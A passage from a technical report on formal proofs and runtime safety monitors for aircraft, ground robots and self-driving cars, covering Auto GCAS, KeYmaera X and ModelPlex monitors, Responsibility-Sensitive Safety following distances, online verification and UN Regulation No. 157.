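The monitor of Păsăreanu and colleagues does not settle this question. It rejects an estimate only when the next command would break a limit, and its model does not include braking. If the aircraft is already in the right-hand section and pointing right, it may roll off the edge under a backup that brakes without steering. A developer who wants to stop the aircraft would have to add braking to the model and recompute the assumption.

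### The F-16 and the X-62A

The US Air Force has used this switching principle since 2014, without any learned component. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors a human pilot's flying. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, a fixed recovery manoeuvre, and compares that path with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the system takes control. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

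The designers also had to keep the system from acting too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes no more than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground. One pilot thought that a single false intervention would make pilots switch the system off. The order of the requirements reflects this concern, with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third.

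These priorities set operating limits for Auto GCAS itself. It does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the design of such a system does not depend on what it supervises, so a neural network could replace the pilot without a new proof of the backup.

In 2023, controllers trained by reinforcement learning manoeuvred the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates, against a crewed F-16 at close range. Safety pilots on board could disengage the controllers. The pilots are a flexible backup, but nobody can prove in advance that they will react in time. Related research works on automatic backups. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) derives safety constraints for a learned autopilot in formation flight, with run-time assurance that prevents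 collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geographic boundary. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tests learned controllers for inspecting spacecraft, using small drones as stand-ins.

### Detecting an exit from the ODD

The monitors described so far check estimates, position or motion. Another kind checks the surroundings to detect when the vehicle leaves its ODD, and can give a warning before the aircraft has strayed off course.

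Torfah and colleagues built a monitor for TaxiNet by training a decision tree on 500 simulations. The tree used the weather, the time of day and the starting position to predict, several time steps ahead, whether the aircraft would deviate too far, which left time to hand over control. The monitor raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, which is consistent with the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had found. The aircraft still left the runway at the skid marks, because they were not among the monitor's inputs. A second version, which added skid marks as an input, handed over to a stand-in for a human driver after ten time steps on the marks and returned control to TaxiNet afterwards.

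These learned boundaries can miss dangers and raise false alarms. Torfah and colleagues accept both errors, because a monitor that never misses a danger would raise so many alarms that operators would ignore it. They gave missed dangers more weight in training, which produced more false alarms but fewer undetected runway exits. The resulting limit on operation is statistical, unlike the limits that Păsăreanu and colleagues derive from a model.

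*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies a similar idea to a car that parks itself. The method starts from possible accidents and traces them back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. While the car drives, a Bayesian network, which combines probabilities from several sources, uses the current measurements to estimate how reliable the car's object detector is. Decision trees trained on simulation runs refine the boundaries of the ODD.

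Someone must inspect these refined boundaries, as the published example shows. For fast driving in heavy rain, one pair of rules places the car inside its ODD when visibility is below about 2,600 m and outside it when visibility is better, the reverse of what an engineer would expect. Two other rules contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain. The simulation data may have contained too few such cases for the tree to learn a sensible limit.

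## Ground robots: from a proved model to the running machine

A robot that measures distances with a laser avoids most of TaxiNet's perception problem, so a proof can deal mainly with how the robot moves. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) derives how much clearance a wheeled robot needs before it may accelerate. Related work turns such proofs into software that checks the robot while it drives.

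### How much clearance a robot needs

In each control cycle, the modelled robot may brake, or remain still if it has already stopped. It may accelerate along a new curve only if every obstacle is further away than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the current speed, A the maximum acceleration, b the braking rate and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second allows for one cycle of full acceleration, in which the robot covers Aε²/2 + εv and gains speed that lengthens its braking distance by A/b times as much. If A is zero, the formula reduces to the braking example at the start of this report, with ε as the reaction time.

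At 1 m/s, with A and b both 1 m/s², a robot that decides every 0.1 seconds needs 0.71 m of clearance. If it decides every 0.5 seconds, it needs 1.75 m, so a robot with a slower computer needs more clearance or a lower speed. Mitsch and colleagues also solve the formula for speed. With a cycle of 0.05 seconds, the same robot may drive at 1.48 m/s when the nearest corridor wall is 1.25 m away, but at 0.61 m/s through a door with 0.25 m of clearance.

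The door speed is low partly because this condition ignores direction, so a door frame beside the robot counts as much as a wall in front of it. A refined proof uses the obstacle's distance from the robot's curved path instead, which allows more driving with the same hardware. For example, a robot might drive at 4 m/s around a circle 2 m in circumference and make a decision once a second. It never gets more than 0.64 m from its starting point, but the simple condition requires at least 4 m of clearance.

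As with the braking car, the loop invariant is that the clearance always exceeds the braking distance. The model places an obstacle at an arbitrary position in each cycle, so the result holds for any obstacle, including the nearest. As with ACAS X, the theorem holds for other values of A, b and ε, and for any route planner whose choices pass the test.

### People, sensor errors and weak brakes

No controller can prevent every collision with a moving obstacle, because a person can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property called passive safety, which means that the robot never collides while it is moving. They assume that no obstacle moves faster than some speed V. While the robot finishes its cycle and brakes, an obstacle can approach by up to

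V(ε + (v + Aε)/b)

and the robot must add this distance to its clearance.

Passive safety still allows a robot to stop in front of a cart that cannot brake in time. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to react and stop. Further versions account for errors in the robot's sensors and brakes. The table applies the formulas to the robot described above, moving at 1 m/s.

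| Conditions | Clearance, 0.1 s cycle | Clearance, 0.5 s cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles | 0.71 m | 1.75 m |
| Obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s | 1.91 m | 3.75 m |
| Moving obstacles that need room to stop (0.5 s reaction, 1 m/s² braking) | 2.91 m | 4.75 m |
| Moving obstacles, position error up to 0.1 m | 2.01 m | 3.85 m |
| Moving obstacles, speed error up to 0.1 m/s | 2.14 m | 4.06 m |
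| Moving obstacles, brakes possibly at half strength | 3.62 m | 6.38 m |

(The paper's own list of clearances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, so the figures here come from its formula.)

A position error adds directly to the required clearance. For a speed error, the robot must assume the highest speed consistent with its measurement, and for uncertain brakes it must assume the weakest braking. Uncertain braking adds far more to the clearance here than sensor error does. The permitted speed can fall to zero. For example, a robot with A and b of 2 m/s² and a 0.1-second cycle is not allowed to drive through the door if people nearby can move at 2 m/s.

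A robot that never moves satisfies all these conditions, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can meet them and still reach a waypoint on a straight lane, or cross an intersection if the crossing vehicle stays above a minimum speed. The intersection proof needs that minimum speed because a vehicle parked in the intersection could block the robot forever.

### Checking the motion against the model

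Any model "necessarily deviates from the real world" (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), so *ModelPlex* uses a verified model to derive a formula that software can evaluate while the robot runs. The formula checks whether the model allows the change between two successive samples of the robot's state, such as its position and speed before and after a control cycle. KeYmaera X proves in advance that the model permits any change that satisfies the formula, so the robot's computer only has to do simple arithmetic.

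Two kinds of monitor check the running robot. A control monitor tests each command before the robot carries it out. For a robot that drives down a corridor at up to speed V, the new speed must be either zero, or between zero and V with at least εV of free distance ahead. A plant monitor tests whether the measured motion fits the physical model. Its conditions are looser than the model's differential equations, because real sensor readings never follow those perfectly, but still strong enough for the safety proof. For example, it checks that the robot has not moved further than its maximum speed allows.

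A failed control check is harmless because the software replaces the command with one the proof covers, such as braking. A failed plant check means the robot or its surroundings have already departed from the model. The robot can still brake, but the proof no longer guarantees that braking will prevent a collision.

### Down to machine code

The formulas that ModelPlex produces are still in real arithmetic, as the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out, and a computer rounds its numbers. This is the same gap that affects proofs about neural networks. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, close it for robot monitors with an automatic series of steps, each with its own proof:

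1. The developer proves a model safe in KeYmaera X.
2. ModelPlex generates the monitors and wraps them, with a safe fallback, around a controller that nobody has verified.
3. VeriPhy replaces each real number with a pair of machine integers that enclose it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown, and the software treats "unknown" as a failure.
4. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the result into machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

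Some parts remain unproved. The developer has to trust the theorem provers, the solver that handles arithmetic, and the isolation that stops the unverified controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. The user must also supply the code that reads the sensors, and the proof assumes that its readings are correct.

The team tried the result on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. Its top speed is 25 cm/s, and its laser measures distance to within 3 cm. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the only driver for the laser was written in Python. At top speed, the robot could travel 5.5 cm in the longest cycle, so it needed at least that much free distance to keep going. A faster driver would have reduced that distance.

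One test used a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to full speed near an obstacle. The control monitor overrode it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped after another 2 cm. In simulations with hostile obstacles or large sensor disturbances, the plant monitor raised an alarm as intended. The paper's text reports that braking then kept the simulated robot safe, which conflicts with a figure caption describing collisions caused by the environment. The paper gives no violation rate for the real robot.

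### How often the model was wrong

The corridor robot moves in a straight line, and its model lets it change speed instantly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, applied the same tools to a car that accelerates and steers in AirSim, a driving simulator. They proved that the modelled car stays within a band around its planned path and obeys the speed limit at each waypoint. They left collision avoidance to the planner, which must choose a clear path.

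The simulator's physics is more detailed than the model's, which produced discrepancies that the monitors could detect. The team allowed the car to deviate by 1 m and ran several automatic controllers, plus amateur human drivers for comparison.

| Track | Speed, automatic controllers | Control check failed | Plant check failed | Plant check failed, human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 4.3–12.6 m/s | 0.1–0.5% | 8–37% | 41% |
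| Tight turns | 3.8–4.7 m/s | 1.0–4.7% | 4–19% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

The car never broke the safety property. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which fits the first two tracks. On the fast track, however, the plant check failed two-thirds of the time, so the proof does not explain the car's safe behaviour there, which was only observed in simulation.

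These rates could help a developer set an operating limit. On the track with medium turns, one type of controller failed the plant check 8 per cent of the time at 6.3 m/s and 14 per cent at 12.6 m/s, so a lower speed limit would keep the car within the conditions covered by the proof more often. The type of controller also matters, since a cruder one that switched between hard left and hard right failed 37 per cent of the time at only 4.3 m/s. Instead of lowering the speed limit, the developer could allow a wider deviation, but the planner would then have to find wider paths.

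### The Autoware study

Autoware is open-source driving software that developers use in research and on real vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines the part that steers the car and controls its speed along a planned path. Ishii adapted the waypoint model of Bohrer and colleagues, proved it again in the current version of KeYmaera X, and wrote monitors for its conditions by hand.

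The car drove 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, once in a simple simulator and once in AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine. Ishii divided the recordings into more than 2,600 short segments for the first and about 2,000 for the second. Each segment follows the car towards one target point. With an allowed error of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
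|---|---|---|
| Outside the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Passed every check and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Passed every check but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Failed a check but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Failed a check and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The model therefore covered about five-sixths of the segments in one simulator and three-quarters in the other. If the allowed position error is reduced to 5 cm, the AWSIM figure drops to 44 per cent. Some failures occurred because the car's acceleration exceeded the model's limit of 1.5 m/s². The experiment limited the controller's commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the recordings contained values of up to 2.5 m/s².

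The zero in the third row held for every error setting Ishii tried. The proof does not guarantee this, because it shows only that some sequence of accelerations would bring the car to its target, and Autoware could have chosen a different one. The zero is therefore experimental evidence that the model captures what matters for reaching the target.

Ishii ran the monitors on recordings after each drive, so they never intervened, and left live intervention to future work. The property concerns only path following, so enforcing it would not stop the car from following a bad path into another vehicle. Keeping a safe distance from other cars requires separate rules.

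### Is the physical world too complicated for proofs?

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind from robots to very capable AI. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only sure way to control such AI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by humans. They expect AI to find most of the proofs, since people can check a proof with simple software even if they do not trust the AI that wrote it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof relative to that model.

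Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects to the first part. A proof is about symbols, so it can only apply to an approximation of the physical world. For the dangers that most worry advocates of proofs, such as engineered diseases, Dickson argues that no adequate model exists and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one.

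Ground robots are a comparatively easy case because a few variables describe their motion, predictions cover a few seconds, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, robotics researchers seldom model the physics. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers and found that 117 described the system as a set of states and transitions, while only 12 used differential equations.

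Monitors partly address Dickson's objection, because developers no longer have to assume that the model is always right. The software checks the model in every cycle and reports when it fails. The AirSim and Autoware results show that this is useful in practice, since they measure how often a simple model fits a more complicated system.

But a monitor can check an assumption only when the robot does something that depends on it. Suppose the robot at the start of this section has worn brakes that deliver 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². While it drives at a steady speed, its motion doesn't reveal the fault. It approaches a wall, measures just over 0.71 m of clearance, and accelerates for one more 0.1-second cycle. When it then brakes, the plant monitor can detect the weak deceleration, but the robot still hits the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. A brake test before each shift would catch the fault in time,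 but someone has to plan for it.

The rest of the objection stands. A monitor is derived from a model, so it can't be built for a system that nobody knows how to model, and it can't check quantities that no sensor measures. It also needs a fallback that still works after the alarm. A robot can brake, but there is no equivalent for a pathogen that has already spread. I would therefore treat the robot results as support for proofs about machines that people can measure and stop, and as weak evidence about the larger proposals.

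### Cheaper proofs about code

AI has greatly reduced the work of proving properties of software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that would have made the properties false. Verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years.

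One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs like this don't show that the whole library is correct, but they could still strengthen a robot's safety case. VeriPhy, for example, relies on memory isolation and on unverified sensor code, and both are plausible targets for such proofs.

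AI might also reduce the work of writing proofs about motion. The waypoint proofs of Bohrer and colleagues needed 868 manual interactions with the theorem prover, most of them simplifications to help its automatic search. But reducing that work would not test the physical model. The value of b can only be found by measuring the brakes, and if it is wrong, even flawless code can still brake too late.

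## Self-driving cars: safe distances and assumed behaviour

The waypoint proofs show that a car stays near its planned path, but they rely on the planner to avoid other traffic. A proof about traffic is harder because the outcome depends on drivers the car does not control. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules set how much room a car must keep and how it must react when it loses that room, assuming other drivers stay within stated limits. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

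"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that test driving could never supply enough evidence of safety, and proposes proof instead. American drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a developer would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever the planning software changed.

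Like a ground robot, a car cannot stop others from hitting it, so RSS aims only to guarantee that the car never causes a collision. It follows the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for every conceivable one. It has five rules: do not hit the car ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

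### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at its hardest rate, b_front, while the rear car accelerates at a rate a for its whole reaction time ρ. The rear car then brakes at b_own or harder. Starting from speed v_r, it covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 while reacting and (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) while braking. The front car, starting from speed v_f, covers v_f²/(2·b_front). The gap must be at least the difference:

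d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_front)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its reaction time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the rear car covers about 15 m while reacting and 120 m while braking, and the front car covers 56 m before stopping. The minimum gap is therefore about 79 m. A reaction time of 1 second raises it to about 103 m.

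Comparing the stopping points is enough only if b_own is smaller than b_front. In that case, once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the cars cannot collide on the way and still have separate stopping points. The formula fails if b_own is the larger rate. For example, with own braking of 8 m/s², front braking of 4 m/s² and a 1-second reaction time, the formula gives a gap of zero, but a car following bumper to bumper would hit the car ahead as soon as that car braked.

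### From one stop to a whole journey

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance d, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds it may still accelerate at up to a. After that it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is still too small.

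The proof is by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. No collision can happen while the gap stays safe. If it shrinks to the minimum safe distance, the car begins its proper response, and that distance is by definition enough to prevent a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument then applies again, so the car never hits the one ahead. If every driver kept to the rules and the assumed limits, there would be no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

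In heavier traffic, the car applies the rules to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks the rule for safe following distance in the KeYmaera X prover. Its loop invariant is that the rear car's stopping point never lies beyond the front car's. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is minimal, since any smaller gap permits a collision in the worst case. A similar pair of proofs covers two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. They left sideways movement for later work because their approach relied on a car stopping between forward and reverse, whereas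 a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to intersections. Mathematicians can prove that the rules prevent collisions when their conditions hold, but the paper treats those conditions as a separate assumption, which may be false on a real road.

### How the assumed values set the envelope

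The values of ρ, a, b_own and b_front determine how the car may drive. The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 30 m/s, with the acceleration a fixed at 2 m/s².

| Assumption | Reaction time | Own braking | Front braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| Slower reaction | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| Stronger own brakes | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
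| Harder braking by the front car | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 135 m |
| Slippery road, both cars at half braking | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 143 m |

The formula also gives the maximum speed for a given gap. With the values in the first row, a car 60 m behind another vehicle may drive no faster than about 25 m/s (92 km/h).

Cautious values make the proof cover more of what other drivers do, but they reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 30 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars carries about 1,280 cars an hour if every car keeps the 79 m gap, and about 2,450 with the 39 m gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this is a choice for society and argue that regulators should set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also proposes adjusting them to local expectations, so the same car could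 have different operating limits in two countries.

### IEEE 2846 and the choice of values

Standard 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, gives a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that any safety model for automated driving must consider. Developers still have to find the numerical values for these assumptions. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that a behaviour is included if it is reasonably foreseeable. A car that always allowed for every conceivable behaviour, such as someone leaping sideways into the road, could hardly drive past a pavement.

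The standard is technology-neutral, so a developer may use RSS or another model. A companion document gives guidance on finding values for a particular scenario, updating them as the scenario develops, and validating them by examining how the safety model behaves when it uses them (IEEE, 2024). The IEEE working group says it has also completed an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025.

Driving data are one source of values. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method by defining scenarios, deciding which movements matter for safety, and expressing reasonably foreseeable behaviour as limits on those movements. The developer must still decide how much of the recorded behaviour to cover. If b_front is set so that 99 per cent of recorded emergency stops fall below it, about one such stop in a hundred will be harder than assumed.

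A broken assumption does not always lead to a crash, because the formula combines several worst cases. Suppose the front car in the first row of the table brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, so the proof no longer applies. If the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops with about 18 m to spare.

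### Objections to RSS

RSS assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds of other vehicles. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead may hit it even if its planner obeys every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can validate perception separately, on recorded data, and use at least two independent sensing systems. If each system dangerously misses a vehicle once in about 30,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both miss it together about once in a billion hours. Developers would then need around 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion. This estimate depends on the failures being unrelated, but thick fog or an unusual vehicle could defeat both systems at once.

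Road friction raises a similar problem, because the car must determine how slippery the road is before it needs to brake. Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their model because including it would make the equations of motion much harder to reason about.

Critics also find the gaps too large. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, replaces the RSS distance with a physical limit for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two identical cars at the same speed, this limit is zero, compared with 79 m in the example. The 79 m gap is about 2.6 seconds of driving, more than the two seconds drivers commonly learn to keep, and other drivers may cut into it. A developer can shorten the gap by fitting better brakes or faster sensors. Less cautious assumptions would also shorten it, but they would leave more real behaviour outside the proof.

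The objection about blame is that a car can obey all five rules and still be in collisions that a more cautious driver would have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a simulated pedestrian and a car collided although RSS classed the behaviour as proper at every time step. A developer who counts only collisions that are the car's fault would not count this one. The fifth rule partly answers the objection by requiring the car to prevent crashes that someone else would cause. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane if that is safe, even if doing so breaks a rule about lane markings.

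Given these limits, some of Mobileye's publicity is overstated. Its paper *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident", and expresses a belief in a thousandfold improvement over human drivers. The theorem supports the first claim only if the sensor readings and assumed values are correct, and it does not address the second.

### Where developers use RSS

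Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye has based its self-driving car on RSS. The company has also proposed a version of RSS for cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a driver-assistance system that brakes early and gently to maintain the RSS distances. Neither source gives intervention rates or the RSS parameter values used in the cars, so it is hard to judge how RSS affects their behaviour in traffic.

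Researchers continue to adapt the rules. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies them to cars that run some of their driving functions on remote computers. Any network delay adds to the reaction time, and in the example above each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 5 m to the gap. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the same-lane rule to space air taxis, and notes that the rule gives no guarantee about traffic flow.

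### Checking each plan against every lawful future

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed online verification, in which a car calculates what nearby road users might do next and checks its own plan against all of those possibilities, instead of using a fixed distance formula. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as other road users behave lawfully.

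Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out the procedure. In each planning cycle, the software does the following:

1. It takes a plan from any planner, which may be a learned one. The plan usually avoids only the most likely movements of other road users.
2. It computes a reachable set for each road user, containing every place that person or vehicle could lawfully occupy at each future moment.
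3. It finds the last point on the plan from which the car could still escape all these sets.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill or swerving onto the hard shoulder, that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
5. If it succeeds, the car may follow the plan up to that point. If it fails, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which is still valid.

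The argument is inductive, as in RSS, because the car keeps one verified fail-safe manoeuvre available until it has verified another. The manoeuvre may combine braking and steering, whereas the RSS rule for following a car relies on braking alone.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee also depends on lawful behaviour, although their prediction can drop a traffic rule for a driver who has already broken it. In the road tests, they also assumed that other vehicles' acceleration would not exceed 5 m/s². If that limit also applies to braking, a front car that brakes at 8 m/s², as in the RSS example, would leave its predicted set. They also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view.

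### Online verification on the road

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds, steered from side to side and ignored obstacles. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it just short. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

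To find out how often the software would interfere in ordinary traffic, they recorded a human driver on a 17 km route near Munich and analysed the recordings afterwards. They report the worst of four drives, in which the software made 6,157 checks and verified 98.36 per cent of them. It failed in 101:

| Cause | Failed checks | Situation really unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
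| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| Vehicle driving off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

The drives took 23 minutes on average, so 101 failed checks amount to roughly 23 seconds of driving. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent. These figures are encouraging, but the driver had right of way on most of the route, and an automated car that braked might have changed how the vehicles around it behaved. More than half of the failures came from gaps in the software or the map, which developers can fix without changing the theorem. Prediction and planning together took about 36 milliseconds, fast enough to run in a moving car.

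*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) includes a user study with an adaptive cruise control system, in which passengers felt safer and more comfortable with the safety layer. BMW helped fund that work, and TUM's *ford trajectory verification* describes a project with Ford on the same idea, but neither source shows that the method runs in a car on sale. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher at University College London, described the guarantee more cautiously as collision-free travel in certain specified road and traffic environments.

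### Preventable collisions in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators also have to decide how much misbehaviour a car must cope with. United Nations Regulation No. 157 prohibits an automated lane-keeping system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It suggests simulating a competent and careful human driver in the same situation to judge what is preventable. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the system is expected only to make the crash less severe.

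The regulation also has a direct rule for a vehicle that cuts in and keeps a steady, slower speed. Provided the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

v_rel/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. This allows 0.35 seconds to react and braking at 6 m/s². For a car at 30 m/s and an intruder at 20 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 m. With the values used earlier, RSS would call any gap under 110 m dangerous in this situation, because it allows for the intruder to brake hard as well. The 12 m marks where a crash becomes inexcusable, not a distance at which anyone should drive.

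*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares this rule with three driver models, two of which appear in the regulation:

| Model | When it reacts | How it brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule | Time to collision falls below the limit | At 6 m/s² after 0.35 s |
| Careful human driver (in the regulation) | After 0.4 s to judge the risk | After a further 0.75 s, building up to about 7.6 m/s² |
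| RSS | Both the lengthwise and the sideways gap are too small | Firmly, with no gentler stage |
| Fuzzy Safety Model (in the regulation) | Either of two risk scores rises above zero | In proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s², after 0.75 s |

The Fuzzy Safety Model uses a stopping-distance formula similar to the one in RSS, but does not assume that the following car accelerates during the reaction time. With both cars at 30 m/s, the modelled driver starts to slow gently when the gap falls below about 75 m and brakes at 4 m/s² once the gap is down to about 35 m.

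The fuzzy model comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), the centre's researchers compared it with RSS and two models from the regulation. They criticised the other three for all-or-nothing braking, which ignores a good driver's habit of slowing down early. The fuzzy model was also the best at classifying situations in real traffic data. Choosing this model makes the requirement on manufacturers stricter, because a driver who anticipates danger avoids more crashes, and the system must avoid those crashes too.

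### From 60 to 130 km/h

The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. Germany had already proposed 130 km/h in September 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the UN vehicle forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022. It took effect in January 2023.

To drive faster than 60 km/h, a system must have the longer detection range and be able to change lanes by itself in an emergency stop, so that it need not halt in fast traffic if the driver fails to take over. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets its own minimum gap, which for a car at that speed is 26.7 m, or 1.6 seconds. The RSS example values would require about 30 m. Above 60 km/h, the car must keep the gap that national law requires.

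No public evidence suggests that a formal proof contributed to the new limit. Under the regulation, manufacturers must submit documents and a hazard analysis, which the authority checks through audits, spot checks and driving tests. A manufacturer could include a proof in its documents but does not have to. The closest link to formal verification is the stopping-distance formula in the Fuzzy Safety Model, and the researchers supported that model with traffic data. Strauss and Mitsch's machine-checked proof appeared after the limit had risen.

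A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would amend the regulation to reword the duty to avoid preventable collisions and require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority. These reports could show where real drivers brake harder or cut in more sharply than assumed in the reference models.

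## Robot arms near people: speed and separation

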